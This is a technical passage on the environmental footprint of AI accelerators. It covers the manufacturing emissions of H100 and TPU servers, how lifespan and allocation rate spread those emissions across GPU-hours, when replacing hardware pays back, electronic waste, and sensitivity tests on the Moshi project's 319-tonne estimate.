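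Making a TPU v6e machine causes 1.8 times the emissions of making a v5e machine, but each v6e chip has 4.7 times the peak computing speed. In Google's fleet, embodied emissions per operation fell by nearly two-thirds from v5e to v6e.

### The H100 server, part by part

López-Rauhut and colleagues took the DGX H100's parts list from Nvidia. They used ADEME's figure for the GPUs and data from Boavizta, an open database of hardware impacts, for everything else. The table shows their figure for each part multiplied by the number of those parts in the server. The last column covers the depletion of minerals and metals and, for parts other than GPUs, some fossil resources.

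| Part | Number | CO2e each | Total CO2e | Share of CO2e | Share of resource depletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 | 270 kg | 2,160 kg | 40% | 17% |
| Memory modules, 64 GB | 32 | 58 kg | 1,859 kg | 34% | 25% |
| Solid-state drives | 10 | 39 or 72 kg | 657 kg | 12% | 6% |
| Power supplies | 6 | 73 kg | 437 kg | 8% | 36% |
| Chassis | 1 | 150 kg | 150 kg | 3% | 5% |
| Processors | 2 | 47 kg | 93 kg | 2% | 10% |
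| Motherboard and assembly | 1 | 73 kg | 73 kg | 1% | 1% |
| Total | | | 5,430 kg | 100% | 100% |

The memory modules cause almost as much CO2e as the GPUs because there are so many of them. Halving the server's memory would reduce its footprint by 17%, to 4.5 tonnes. Using Nvidia's figure of 164 kg per GPU instead of 270 kg would reduce it by 16%, to 4.58 tonnes. A wrong guess about memory can therefore cause as large an error as a disputed GPU figure, but the amount of memory is much easier to check because manufacturers and cloud companies usually publish it.

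With Nvidia's value, the manufacturing impact per GPU-hour drops from 32 g to 27 g. In France, with measured server power, the total falls from 88 g to 83 g. Part of this drop occurs because Nvidia's value excludes emissions from delivering the GPUs. Adding ADEME's 35 kg for delivery to Nvidia's value limits the reduction in the server's footprint to 10%.

Google's data also suggest that memory is important. The v5e's host has 512 GB of ordinary memory and the v6e's has 1,536 GB. Schneider and colleagues identify this increase as the main reason manufacturing emissions nearly doubled between the two machines. The host's manufacturing and transport emissions rose by about 1,230 kg. If the extra memory had caused all of this rise, each extra gigabyte would account for 1.2 kg. Other parts of the host also changed, so this is reasonably consistent with the Moshi study's figure of 0.9 kg per gigabyte.

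Estimates of memory's impact also depend on chip density. The Moshi study assumes 2.66 GB per square centimetre, so a 64 GB module needs 24 cm² of silicon, which accounts for 53 of the module's 58 kg. Doubling the density would cut the module's impact by almost half if the impact per square centimetre stayed the same.

The figure for the processors shows the risk of combining databases. Each Intel processor has 19 cm² of silicon and an impact of 47 kg, while the Grace processor in ADEME's results has less than 8 cm² and an impact of 76 kg. If the Intel processors had Grace's impact per square centimetre, each one's impact would be about 187 kg, and the server's total would rise by 5%. The true increase might be smaller, since a processor assembled from several small chips loses less silicon to defects. But the gap between the two processors suggests that some of the GPUs' 40% share reflects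 a stricter method for GPUs than for processors.

The parts list also omits fans, network cards and the NVSwitch chips that connect the GPUs. Their emissions could be significant. The network card in Google's v5p host has three times the manufacturing emissions of the one in the v4 host, because of its more advanced chips and larger memory. ADEME's teardown of the unit that holds four GH200 cards gives emissions of 129 kg for the unit alone, including 55 kg for its own main chip. The 5.43-tonne figure may therefore understate the emissions of the equipment around the GPUs and overstate those of the GPUs themselves.

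### Stand-ins and spending

Before these studies appeared, analysts had to borrow figures from other hardware. For BLOOM, Luccioni and colleagues assumed 150 kg for each A100. According to Schneider and colleagues, the original source of that figure called it "arbitrary". It is close to the 142 kg that ADEME later found for the A100, but it would be almost 2.5 times too high for an L4 and far too low for a TPU v5p.

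Estimates for whole servers depend even more on which product is used as a stand-in. Wu and colleagues estimated 1,808 kg for a GPU server based on Apple's assessment of its Mac Pro, a desktop computer. That is below the range for Google's TPU machines, about 2,300 to 4,670 kg, and a third of the Moshi study's result for a DGX H100. A desktop has far less memory and fewer power supplies than an AI server, so adjusting for its graphics cards does not make the two equivalent.

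Falk and colleagues criticise Li and colleagues (2025) for a similar reason. Li and colleagues used an assessment of the Dell R740, a general-purpose server, as the baseline for every AI system and scaled it by area and power. This assumes that impact grows with power or area at the same rate in an AI system as in the R740. But memory modules and drives have a large manufacturing impact and draw little power, while GPUs draw most of the power in an AI server. Two servers that differ only in memory may therefore have almost the same power rating but very different manufacturing footprints.

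Published assessments of ordinary servers also vary too much to provide a safe default. Schneider and colleagues cite a review by Ji and colleagues of six server assessments, with results from 423 to 15,593 kg, so the choice of assessment could change an estimate by up to 37-fold. Working from a parts list is better, even with imperfect factors, because it reflects the machine in question and lets the analyst see which assumptions to improve.

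Spend-based accounting multiplies the price of equipment by the average emissions per dollar in the relevant industry, so it does not require a parts list. It is useful for a first estimate of a company's purchases, but it is poorly suited to GPUs, whose prices depend heavily on scarcity and profit margins. If a shortage raises the price of a server by 50%, the estimate also rises by 50%, although the server contains the same parts. A discount for a large customer lowers the estimate in the same way. Improvements at the factory do not affect the estimate unless the industry average changes.

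Company totals can also mislead, even when the data behind them are good. Google's annual emissions report counts all of a machine's manufacturing emissions in the year of purchase, while a life cycle assessment spreads them over the machine's life. Schneider and colleagues give this as the largest reason why hardware manufacturing made up about 32% of Google's corporate emissions in 2023 but only about 25% of the life-cycle emissions of its AI machines. Both shares use market-based accounting for electricity. The corporate share rises when the company expands quickly, regardless of how clean its hardware is, and it includes equipment unrelated to AI.

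### Copper, connectors and power supplies

The parts with the largest climate impact often contribute little to the depletion of minerals and metals. The table shows the shares for making one A100, calculated from ADEME's component data.

| Part of the A100 | Share of CO2e | Share of mineral and metal depletion |
|---|---|---|
| Main chip and memory | 83% | 3% |
| Circuit board | 6% | 14% |
| Voltage regulators | 6% | 2% |
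| Heatsink | 4% | 80% |
| Casing | 1% | 1% |

The heatsink accounts for such a large share because it is 98% copper by weight. The board's share comes partly from the gold in its pins and connectors. Smaller chips or better yields would reduce the card's carbon footprint but would barely affect this indicator. A liquid-cooled card would have no conventional heatsink, so its result could be very different, but ADEME's report does not cover that case.

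The ranking of components also changes when averages replace measurements. In ADEME's area-based estimate for the H100, the circuit board accounts for 71% of mineral and metal depletion and the heatsink for 19%. The model applies the average metal content of the eight cards' boards and of seven heatsinks, while the A100's figures come from chemical analysis of that card. The averages matter less for carbon, because the heatsink and board have small shares in both estimates.

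The server's six power supplies are the largest contributor to its resource depletion impact, at 36%, compared with 17% for the GPUs. The Moshi study calculates the power supplies' impact by multiplying an assumed weight of 3 kg each by a general factor per kilogram. This estimate is less certain than one based on a teardown. It would fall by half if each unit weighed 1.5 kg, but the power supplies would still account for a larger share than the GPUs.

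Connectors can contribute even more to mineral and metal depletion than power supplies. The NVLink connectors on the GH200, which link it to other GPUs, cause 64% of the card's depletion but only 0.5% of its manufacturing CO2e. In the unit that holds four of these cards, the connectors cause 87% of the depletion, and the unit causes about as much depletion as all four cards together. The Moshi parts list has no separate entry for such connectors, so the resource depletion calculated from it is probably too low.

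### The data centre itself

A data-centre building also has embodied emissions, from its concrete, steel, and cooling and power equipment. Schneider and colleagues used Google's figures for new construction, spread them over 20 years and divided them among machines according to electricity use. Over six years, this adds 59 kg to the emissions of each TPU v5e and 218 kg to those of each v5p. Construction accounts for less than 5% of the TPUs' total life-cycle emissions but 15–20% of their embodied emissions.

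In all five TPU generations, emissions from constructing the building come to about 0.40 kg per watt of average machine power over six years, or 0.27 kg over four. If the H100 server in the running example drew 7.79 kW throughout those four years, its share of those emissions would be roughly 2.1 tonnes. If it worked 60% of the time and idled for the rest, its average power would be 5.4 kW and its share roughly 1.4 tonnes. Including the building would raise the server's embodied emissions from 5.4 tonnes to between 6.9 and 7.5 tonnes, and add 9 to 12 g to each GPU-hour.

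The estimate assumes a data centre like Google's. At the French supercomputer used for Lucie 7B, the yearly share for cooling and power equipment was larger, roughly half that of the servers. An operator that moves into an existing building might cause fewer new emissions, but an attributional assessment would still assign the servers a share of the emissions from the original construction.

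## Lifespan and the spreading of manufacturing impact over use

The running example assigns 32 g of CO2e from manufacturing to each GPU-hour. That figure depends as much on the number of useful hours the GPU will deliver as on the 679 kg of CO2e emitted in making the GPU and its share of the server. Analysts have to assume the number of hours, because nobody knows it until the owner gets rid of the hardware.

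### The amortisation rule

The amortisation rule is the embodied part of the general formula for a single GPU-hour. It divides the manufacturing impact *M* equally among the useful hours, which are the lifespan *L* multiplied by the allocation rate *A*:

Embodied impact per useful hour = *M* ÷ (*L* × *A*)

The table applies it to the H100 server, with 679 kg per GPU and an allocation rate of 60%.

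| Lifespan | Useful hours | CO2e per GPU-hour | Compared with 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5,256 | 129 g | +300% |
| 2 years | 10,512 | 65 g | +100% |
| 3 years | 15,768 | 43 g | +33% |
| 4 years | 21,024 | 32 g | none |
| 6 years | 31,536 | 22 g | −33% |
| 8 years | 42,048 | 16 g | −50% |

A one-year change in assumed lifespan affects the manufacturing impact per unit of use more when the lifespan is short. Shortening the assumed lifespan from four years to three raises that impact by 33%, but lowering it by 33% requires extending the lifespan to six years.

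An analyst who considers two years and six years equally likely should therefore average the two resulting estimates, not the lifespans. The estimates are 65 g and 22 g, which average 43 g, a third more than the 32 g for four years. For a fleet in which half the GPUs last two years and half last six, the four-year figure is correct, because dividing all the fleet's manufacturing emissions by all its useful hours gives 32 g.

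Lifespan matters most for indicators that depend on manufacturing. Lees-Perasso and colleagues tested an A100 used for inference in France and found that cutting its lifespan from three years to one raised the total impact of a GPU-hour by 10% to 200%, depending on the indicator.

### Two figures for the same GPU

The table shows how much the assumed hours can matter by comparing the A100 values that Luccioni and colleagues used for BLOOM with those of Lees-Perasso and colleagues.

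| | BLOOM study | ADEME report |
|---|---|---|
| Embodied impact of the GPU | 150 kg | 142 kg |
| Lifespan | 6 years | 3 years |
| Allocation rate | 85% | 100% |
| Useful hours | 44,676 | 26,280 |
| CO2e per GPU-hour | 3.4 g | 5.4 g |

The second figure is 60% higher. Halving the lifespan doubles the result, the higher allocation rate reduces it by 15%, and the slightly smaller starting impact reduces it by another 5%. For BLOOM's 1.08 million GPU-hours, the embodied emissions of the GPUs alone would be 3.6 tonnes by the first calculation and 5.8 tonnes by the second.

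The ADEME report's methods chapter gives a training GPU 17,082 useful hours, or three years at 65% utilisation, but its results use 26,280. With the smaller number, the same 142 kg would come to 8.3 g per GPU-hour. Anyone who borrows a per-hour figure from a study needs to check how many hours the study divided by.

### Four meanings of "lifespan"

Physical life ends when the hardware breaks and nobody repairs it. Accounting life is the period over which a company spreads the purchase price in its books. First use ends when the owner stops using the hardware for its original job, often because a newer chip does the work more cheaply. A second use may follow, such as inference on a GPU bought for training, or work for a buyer of used equipment.

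Under the amortisation rule, a server's manufacturing impact is spread over its first and second use combined, because both deliver useful hours. Most of the available evidence covers a different period.

### Evidence on how long accelerators last

Lees-Perasso and colleagues found no reference study that gives an average lifespan for GPUs used in AI. They chose three years, relying partly on interviews with people in the industry. Their report gives the range from these interviews as two to four years in one chapter and one to four in another.

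Their other evidence is a study that found a lifespan of three years at a supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs, which its operator retired in 2019. The description fits Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Titan ran from 2012 to 2019, so the three years can only describe individual GPUs, not the whole machine. Those GPUs were also several generations older than the A100.

Falk and colleagues cite Titan and Meta's training of Llama 3 as evidence that AI hardware has a short operational life. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faulty GPU memory another 72. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a GPU, the annual failure rate would be about 9%, and the average GPU would last 11 years if that rate stayed constant. Some of the GPUs presumably returned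 to service after a restart or repair. Failures may become more common with age, but Meta's data don't support a physical life of only three years.

Some hardware lasts much longer. For their 2026 study of local AI training, López-Rauhut and colleagues borrowed eight models of graphics card, the oldest from 2015, and all eight could still train an image model. These cards had probably been used less heavily than GPUs in a data centre, and the sample excluded cards that had already failed. The study still suggests that owners retire many GPUs before they break.

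Companies assume longer server lives in their accounts than ADEME's interviews suggest, but they have recently revised those lives in opposite directions. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the accounting life of some of its servers and network equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. In the same month, Meta raised the accounting life of most of its servers to five and a half years. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry argued that large technology companies were assuming unrealistically long lives to make their profits look higher, given that Nvidia's product cycle is only two to three years.

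Burry's argument concerns the financial value of the chips. A GPU can lose most of its market value in three years and still do useful work for another three. In that case its accounting life was too long, but six years is still the right lifespan for the environmental calculation. Companies also have a reason to choose a long accounting life, because it lowers the yearly expense. For first use in a large data centre, three to six years seems a fair range, which includes the four years in the running example, while one year is hard to defend as an average.

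### Why heavy use may shorten life

The amortisation rule treats lifespan and allocation rate as separate inputs, but heavy use can shorten a chip's life. *Aging-aware CPU Core Management for Embodied Carbon Amortization in Cloud LLM Inference* (Hewage, Ilager and colleagues) describes one way this happens in CPUs. Work puts electrical stress on the transistors, which raises the voltage they need to switch. Most of the change disappears when the stress stops, but a little remains each time. Over the years this slows the circuits until the CPU can no longer run reliably at its original speed.

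If obsolescence ends a GPU's life, its lifespan is a fixed number of years, and using it more reduces the embodied impact of each hour. If wear ends its life, the number of working hours is fixed instead. Suppose an H100 wears out after 21,024 hours of work. It would last four years at an allocation rate of 60% and 2.7 years at 90%, but its embodied impact would be 32 g per GPU-hour in both cases. An analyst who raised the allocation rate to 90% but kept the four-year lifespan would underestimate it at 22 g.

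Real hardware probably lies between these extremes. ADEME's assumptions of a short life and constant use are at least consistent with each other, whereas GPUs would have to withstand continuous work unusually well to last six years at 100% utilisation.

Processors can wear even when idle. Hewage and colleagues simulated a cluster of 22 H100 servers handling requests recorded on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Most CPU cores had no inference work most of the time, but they stayed awake for the operating system and continued to age. Putting spare cores into a deep sleep and sharing the work evenly among the others lowered the CPUs' yearly embodied carbon by an estimated 38%, equivalent to making them last 60% longer. The simulation estimated aging only for CPUs, not GPUs.

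### Charging more to the early years

The rule gives every useful hour the same share of the manufacturing impact, however old the hardware is. In *Towards Data-center Level Carbon Modeling and Optimization for Deep Learning Inference*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2024) propose using an accounting method, double-declining balance, that assigns more of the impact to the early years. Each year it assigns a fixed percentage of the impact not yet assigned, and that percentage is twice the equal-share rate. For hardware with a five-year life, equal shares are 20% of the total each year. Double-declining balance assigns 40% in the first year and 40% of the remaining 60%, or 24% of the total, in the second.

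For an H100 used over four years, the rate is 50%. Each GPU-hour is then assigned 65 g in the first year, 32 g in the second and 16 g in each of the last two, if the remainder is assigned to the final year. With equal shares, each GPU-hour is assigned 32 g in every year.

The choice can reverse a comparison between old and new hardware. Ji and colleagues considered a user in 2023 who could run an image model on an A10G, a GPU then in its fourth year, or a new RTX 5000 Ada. The table gives each GPU's emissions for one year of the same workload, recalculated from their inputs. Their published totals differ by less than 4 kg.

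| Method | A10G | RTX 5000 Ada | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal yearly shares | 352 kg | 324 kg | RTX 5000 Ada |
| Front-loaded shares | 331 kg | 357 kg | A10G |

One argument for front-loading is that someone who insists on the newest chip gives manufacturers more reason to produce it than someone who takes a used one. Front-loading also reflects how quickly the hardware loses value. But the older GPUs in this example use more electricity for the same work under either accounting method. Both methods add up to the same total over the hardware's life, so the choice only moves emissions between users. If a company trains models on its newest GPUs and later uses them for inference, front-loading shifts manufacturing emissions from inference to training.

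Accounting methods can also distort estimates of when a hardware replacement breaks even. Ji and colleagues give an example in which an RTX 5000 Ada replaces an A10G after three years. If all the new card's manufacturing emissions are counted immediately, the replacement breaks even 6.6 years after the A10G's release. If they are spread in equal yearly shares, it breaks even at 4.3 years. By then the new card has run for only 1.3 years, and about three-quarters of its manufacturing emissions have not yet been counted. Those emissions were released when the card was made, so 6.6 years is the better guide to the climate effect.

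### When a longer life saves nothing

Lees-Perasso and colleagues warn that assuming a longer life for a GPU card lowers the manufacturing emissions attributed to each GPU-hour, but not the emissions from making the card. Manufacturing emissions fall only if the owner buys fewer new cards.

A company with 1,200 GPUs that each last four years has to buy 300 a year to keep the fleet at that size. If it keeps each GPU for six years, it needs to buy only 200 a year, and manufacturing emissions fall by a third. But if it continues to buy 300 a year, the fleet grows to 1,800 GPUs, manufacturing emissions stay the same and electricity use rises. The embodied impact per GPU-hour is a third lower in both cases.

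The second outcome is quite likely in AI, because companies often buy new cards to add computing power rather than to replace broken ones. Microsoft extended the accounting life of its servers from four years to six in 2022. Yet according to Hewage and colleagues, the company's embodied emissions rose by 30.9% over four years while its operational emissions fell by 6.3%. The increase reflects Microsoft's overall expansion, including new buildings, so it does not measure server replacement.

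Likewise, a higher allocation rate reduces manufacturing emissions only if fuller use of existing cards means the company needs fewer of them.

### When replacement pays

Replacing working hardware causes new manufacturing emissions now in return for lower electricity use later. For a fixed amount of computing, the time needed to recover them is:

Payback time = manufacturing impact of the new hardware ÷ (electricity saved per year × carbon intensity)

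The old hardware's manufacturing impact doesn't appear, because scrapping the hardware cannot undo it.

With measured power and an allocation rate of 60%, an H100 in the running example uses about 7,100 kWh a year, including overheads. Suppose a new GPU draws the same power and making it emits 679 kg of CO2e. If it is twice as fast, it replaces two old GPUs and saves 7,100 kWh a year, but if it is only 25% faster, it replaces one and a quarter and saves about 1,770 kWh a year.

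| Carbon intensity | New GPU twice as fast | New GPU 25% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 g/kWh (a very clean grid) | 9.6 years | 38 years |
| 41 g/kWh (France) | 2.3 years | 9.3 years |
| 384 g/kWh (United States) | 3 months | 1 year |

On the US grid, even the modest improvement quickly saves enough electricity to offset the emissions from manufacturing the new GPU. In France, this would take longer than the GPU is likely to last. On the very clean grid, neither replacement makes sense for the climate. Mineral depletion is different because saving electricity saves almost no minerals.

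Such payback times are sensitive to their inputs. Ji and colleagues modelled replacing the processors, mainboard and GPU of a server that runs a language model with 8 billion parameters, in New York State, at 30% utilisation. The payback time was 0.56 years when they counted only the emissions from making the chips. Multiplying those emissions by 7.6 to cover circuit boards and other parts raised it to 4.28 years, longer than the four-year life that Dell assumes for its servers. The multiplier comes from the mainboard of an ordinary Dell server and is probably too high for a GPU. In ADEME's results for the A100, the main chip and its memory account for 83% of the card's manufacturing emissions, which implies a multiplier of only 1.2.

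Rated power can also exaggerate the benefit of replacing hardware. When Ji and colleagues used rated power to compare another pair of systems running a small language model, the newer one saved 112 kg of CO2e a year. With measured GPU power, the saving fell to about 10 kg, because the old GPU had been running far below its rating.

The time a hardware replacement takes to offset its manufacturing impact also depends on the type of work. Replacing the V100 with the A10G took an average of 3.3 years to do so across ten AI models, and 4.2 years for large language models. For one group of language models, the newer system was slower, so the replacement never offset its manufacturing impact.

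### Six years of upgrades on a small server

López-Rauhut and colleagues tested the replacement decision in more detail in their study of local training, published in November 2026. They looked back over the six years from January 2021 to December 2026, which let them use real hardware and software instead of forecasts.

The researchers trained a vision transformer, a common type of image model, on a server with one GPU and recorded the whole server's electricity use every second with a wattmeter. From these measurements they calculated the emissions of several strategies for keeping or replacing hardware. All began with a server and an RTX 2080 Ti, bought in 2019. The owner could keep that GPU, replace it with an RTX A6000 in 2021, or make that replacement and then switch to an RTX 5000 Ada in 2024. In another scenario, the owner bought a whole new server with each new GPU.

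The table gives total emissions when the daily number of training images stays constant and the owner switches the server off between jobs. "Initial use" is the share of the day that this work keeps the original GPU busy.

| Country and initial use | Keep old GPU | Replace GPU once | Replace GPU twice | Replace server and GPU twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 30% | 1,049 kg | +23% | +44% | +269% |
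| Sweden, 90% | 1,161 kg | +18% | +37% | +240% |
| Germany, 30% | 1,956 kg | 0% | +10% | +130% |
| Germany, 90% | 3,872 kg | −13% | −10% | +51% |
| Poland, 30% | 2,828 kg | −8% | −3% | +81% |
| Poland, 90% | 6,480 kg | −18% | −18% | +18% |

The first replacement helps most where electricity is carbon-intensive and the GPU is heavily used. In Germany at 90% utilisation, it adds 253 kg of manufacturing emissions and cuts emissions from electricity by about 750 kg. The second adds 227 kg and cuts only about 120 kg, because the 2024 card is not much more efficient than the one it replaces and has only three years to offset its manufacturing emissions.

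That last point depends on an unusual assumption about lifespan. López-Rauhut and colleagues end the life of all the hardware in January 2027, so they assign the RTX 5000 Ada its full manufacturing impact after three years. They reason that the owner chose to buy the card and the harm has already happened. If the card stayed in use for six years and only half its impact were counted in the study period, the second replacement in Germany would roughly break even.

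Replacing the rest of the server is harder to justify. Each new server adds about 1,180 kg of emissions and, in the model, saves no electricity, because the GPU does nearly all the computing. Buying new servers therefore increases emissions even in Poland.

Software had a larger effect than new GPUs in some cases. Failing to update PyTorch, the software framework that ran the training, raised total emissions in Germany by 23% at low use and 35% at high use. A new GPU there cut emissions by at most 13%. Updates also let the old GPU handle a workload that began at 30% use and doubled every three years.

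These savings disappear if the owner uses the faster hardware to do more work. In one scenario, the owner increases the workload after every upgrade to keep the GPU busy 90% of the time. Emissions are then 4.7 tonnes higher in Germany and 8.9 tonnes higher in Poland than with a constant workload, far more than any upgrade saves.

New hardware also increases the other impacts in every country. One new GPU raises mineral and metal depletion by 10%, two raise it by 19%, and two new servers with GPUs raise it by 266%. In Germany, the scarcity-weighted water use of manufacturing is more than a thousand times that of generating the electricity, so no efficiency gain could offset it.

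The study covers a single type of training on a small server and excludes cooling. Its manufacturing figures are meant to give only an order of magnitude. The study is good evidence for a university laboratory but not for a company with thousands of GPUs.

### Replacement cycles in large data centres

*CEO-DC* (Rodríguez Álvarez, Constantinescu and colleagues, 2025) models the decision to replace hardware in large data centres, with separate tests for emissions and money. A replacement passes the emissions test if making and running the new hardware emits less than continuing to run the old hardware, and it passes the financial test if buying and running the new hardware costs less. A replacement can therefore pass one test and fail the other.

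One study took the speed and energy use of accelerators released between 2018 and 2024 from the MLPerf benchmarks and extrapolated the trends. On a grid with the world average carbon intensity of 400 g/kWh, replacing hardware every four years reduced emissions for every benchmark. Financially, however, a cycle of less than four years didn't pay for itself for 72% of the benchmarks, and for half of them even six years wasn't long enough. On average, replacement became profitable after about six years, which is close to the hardware lifespan that large companies assume in their accounts.

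Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues then calculated how large an extra charge on electricity emissions would persuade operators to replace hardware sooner. The charge would have to be $87 per tonne of CO2e for a five-year replacement cycle and $512 for a four-year cycle. The average carbon price worldwide was $32 per tonne.

Their estimated savings are much larger than those in the local training study. In countries with carbon-intensive electricity, such as Poland, replacing four-year-old hardware would cut the associated emissions by 75%. In France, the same replacement would reduce emissions only if energy efficiency doubles in less than 63 months.

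Several assumptions help explain the large savings. The model assumes the hardware is always fully used, whereas the small server was often switched off, and the data-centre chips it compares improved faster than the workstation cards. Where measurements are missing, it uses rated power, which Ji and colleagues found can overstate the benefit. It also counts only greenhouse gases, and Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues acknowledge that frequent replacement could worsen water use, mineral depletion and hazardous waste.

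Growth is an even bigger problem for the estimated savings. In the benchmarks, energy efficiency improves 43% a year, while the International Energy Agency's central projection implies that computing capacity will grow 60% a year, or 6.6-fold over four years. Only 28% of the benchmarks improve fast enough for an operator to grow at that pace without increasing emissions. A shorter replacement cycle can lower the emissions of each computation while total emissions rise.

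### Replacing GPUs without replacing the server

The parts of a server can have different lifespans. Hewage and colleagues argue that new generations of CPUs bring little benefit for inference, whereas new GPUs bring a lot, so the CPUs and the equipment around them could stay in service longer.

In the running example, the GPU accounts for 270 kg of the 679 kg embodied impact. If the owner replaced the GPU after three years but kept the rest of the server for six, the embodied impact would be 30 g per GPU-hour, compared with 43 g if the whole server lasted three years. Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues estimate that designs able to accept new accelerators could avoid 50–75% of the embodied emissions of an upgrade.

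Technical limits often prevent this. The connection between accelerators and main processors gets faster every few years, and part of it is built into the processors. Hewage and colleagues add that when a processor fails, cloud companies tend to also replace its mainboard and other attached parts, because compatible spares are hard to find.

### Second use and electronic waste

When hardware has a second owner, analysts need a rule for dividing its manufacturing impact. Suppose an H100 works for four years at an allocation rate of 60%, then for three more years at 40% at another company. It delivers a total of 31,536 useful hours, and spreading the impact evenly over them gives both owners 22 g per hour. Alternatively, analysts could assign the full impact to the first owner, at 32 g per hour, and none to the second.

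Either rule accounts for all 679 kg. But if the first owner assumes a long total life and reports 22 g, while the second treats used hardware as free of embodied impact, a third of the manufacturing emissions is missing from both footprints.

Reusing an old GPU reduces emissions only if the buyer would otherwise have bought new hardware. It can increase emissions if the old GPU runs on a carbon-intensive grid and replaces a more efficient GPU.

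Hardware that is not reused becomes electronic waste, and ADEME's results show why a carbon footprint is a poor measure of the damage from disposal. Disposing of an A100 emits 2 kg of CO2e, under 2% of the card's embodied emissions, but causes almost as much freshwater toxicity as manufacturing it. If the card is used for training in France for three years, disposal accounts for a third of its lifetime freshwater toxicity, a total that includes the toxicity from its electricity use.

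Lees-Perasso and colleagues give no credit for recycled metal that replaces newly mined metal, so recovering the copper in the heatsink would not lower their result for mineral depletion. They also exclude the work of preparing equipment for reuse.

Replacing hardware less often reduces annual waste. An A100 card weighs 1.5 kg, so the owner of a 20,000-card cluster would discard about 10 tonnes of cards a year by replacing them every three years, or 5 tonnes by replacing them every six. These figures exclude the servers that hold the cards.

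## How far the total moves when the assumptions change

Server power, PUE and carbon intensity change the operational part of an estimate, while lifespan, allocation rate and the impact of manufacturing change the embodied part. The effect on the total follows from a simple rule:

Change in total = operational share × change in operational part + embodied share × change in embodied part

In the original running example, operation causes 67% of the emissions in France, and embodied emissions make up the other 33%. Lowering PUE from 1.25 to 1.10 cuts the operational part by 12%, so the total falls by 67% of 12%, or 8%. Extending the lifespan from four years to six cuts the embodied part by 33%, so the total falls by 33% of 33%, or 11%. The number of GPU-hours multiplies both parts, so a 10% error in that number always produces a 10% error in the total.

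### The footprint of the Moshi project

The running example comes from the Moshi project, for which López-Rauhut and colleagues counted 3.26 million GPU-hours, equal to one GPU working for 372 years. Most of the count comes from Kyutai's logs of individual runs, but Kyutai supplied a single total for Helium, the text model Moshi builds on.

| Indicator | Total | Embodied share |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 5.2 GWh | none |
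| Primary energy | 68 million MJ | 2% |
| Greenhouse gases | 319 tonnes CO2e | 33% |
| Abiotic depletion | 8.2 kg antimony eq. | 97% |
| Water | 18.5 million litres | not estimated |

The electricity would supply 727 people in France for a year, and the emissions equal the annual carbon footprint of 39 people there. The paper's table swaps the labels on two of the detailed water results. The formulas and the main text show that electricity production accounts for 17.5 million litres and data-centre cooling for 1.05 million.

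About 87 of the 319 tonnes come from the electricity assigned to fans, drives, network cards and other parts. Measurements of similar servers suggest that this electricity figure is too high.

Which training runs are counted affects the total far more than any assumption about the hardware. Training the final versions of all Moshi's components took less than 4% of the GPU-hours, which corresponds to less than 13 tonnes. The rest went on experiments, tuning, debugging, failed runs and tests after the main training. Counting only the final runs would make the total at least 25 times smaller, even with the same server, PUE and lifespan.

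Location is another large uncertainty. López-Rauhut and colleagues based their whole estimate on a computer in Paris, although Kyutai also rented servers at an unspecified location for three months. If a tenth of the GPU-hours had run on the average US grid, the total would be about 499 tonnes, or 56% higher. The share that ran on the rented servers is not publicly known.

### Changing one assumption at a time

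López-Rauhut and colleagues recalculated their results for different values of PUE (1.25 in their baseline), GPU power fraction (95%), lifespan (four years) and allocation rate (60%).

| Assumption changed | Electricity | Primary energy | Greenhouse gases | Abiotic depletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUE of 1.10 | −12% | −12% | −8% | under 1% |
| PUE of 1.40 | +12% | +12% | +8% | under 1% |
| Power fraction of 70% | −15% | −15% | −10% | under 1% |
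| Power fraction of 50% | −27% | −27% | −18% | −1% |
| Lifespan of 3 years | none | +1% | +11% | +32% |
| Lifespan of 6 years | none | −1% | −11% | −32% |
| Allocation rate of 40% | none | +1% | +17% | +48% |
| Allocation rate of 90% | none | −1% | −11% | −32% |

Lifespan doesn't affect the estimate of how much electricity the project used. For abiotic depletion, PUE and server power hardly matter, and an error in the allocation rate produces an almost equal percentage error in the result. In France, the greenhouse gas estimate falls between these extremes because the grid's emissions are low, so manufacturing accounts for a third of the total.

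The percentages also depend on how far the researchers moved each input. Halving the power fraction is a much larger change than raising PUE from 1.25 to 1.40. López-Rauhut and colleagues call the 50% case extreme and consider 70% more realistic. An allocation rate of 40%, by contrast, is not far below some published assumptions.

López-Rauhut and colleagues conclude that embodied estimates are more sensitive to assumptions than operational ones. This is true when each is considered separately, because the embodied formula divides by its uncertain inputs. The effect on total emissions also depends on how much of the total is embodied and how much is operational, and on most electricity grids the operational inputs change the total more.

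They also note that their main findings hold in every test, including that final training accounts for a small share of the GPU-hours. But the tests could not have changed that finding, because the calculation applies the same server power, PUE and lifespan to every run, so changing any of them scales the estimates for all runs equally. Testing it would require separate power readings for early experiments, debugging and long training runs.

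None of the tests varied the manufacturing impact itself, which affects the total in the same way as lifespan. Using Nvidia's lower figure for the GPUs would reduce the Moshi total by 5%. The impact could also be higher than assumed. *CarbonClarity* (2025) replaces single values for chip manufacturing with probability distributions based on public data about factory processes. For processes from 28 to 7 nanometres, the 95th percentile is up to 1.6 times the average per square centimetre of chip. If the manufacturing impact of every server part were 1.6 times the assumed value, the Moshi total would rise by 20%. That probably overstates the uncertainty, because the server also contains metal parts and power supplies, and errors in different components may partly cancel out.

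### How the grid changes the ranking

The next table applies the same changes to the Moshi project in other places. The results are calculated from López-Rauhut and colleagues' inputs. The 5 g/kWh case is hypothetical and represents a company that uses market-based accounting and has wind and solar contracts for almost all its electricity.

| Carbon intensity | Total | Embodied share | PUE of 1.10 | Power fraction of 50% | Lifespan of 6 years | Allocation rate of 40% |
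|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 g/kWh (hypothetical) | 131 t | 80% | −2% | −5% | −27% | +40% |
| 35 g/kWh (Sweden) | 288 t | 36% | −8% | −17% | −12% | +18% |
| 41 g/kWh (France) | 319 t | 33% | −8% | −18% | −11% | +17% |
| 384 g/kWh (United States) | 2,110 t | 5% | −11% | −26% | −2% | +2% |
| 612 g/kWh (Poland) | 3,310 t | 3% | −12% | −26% | −1% | +2% |

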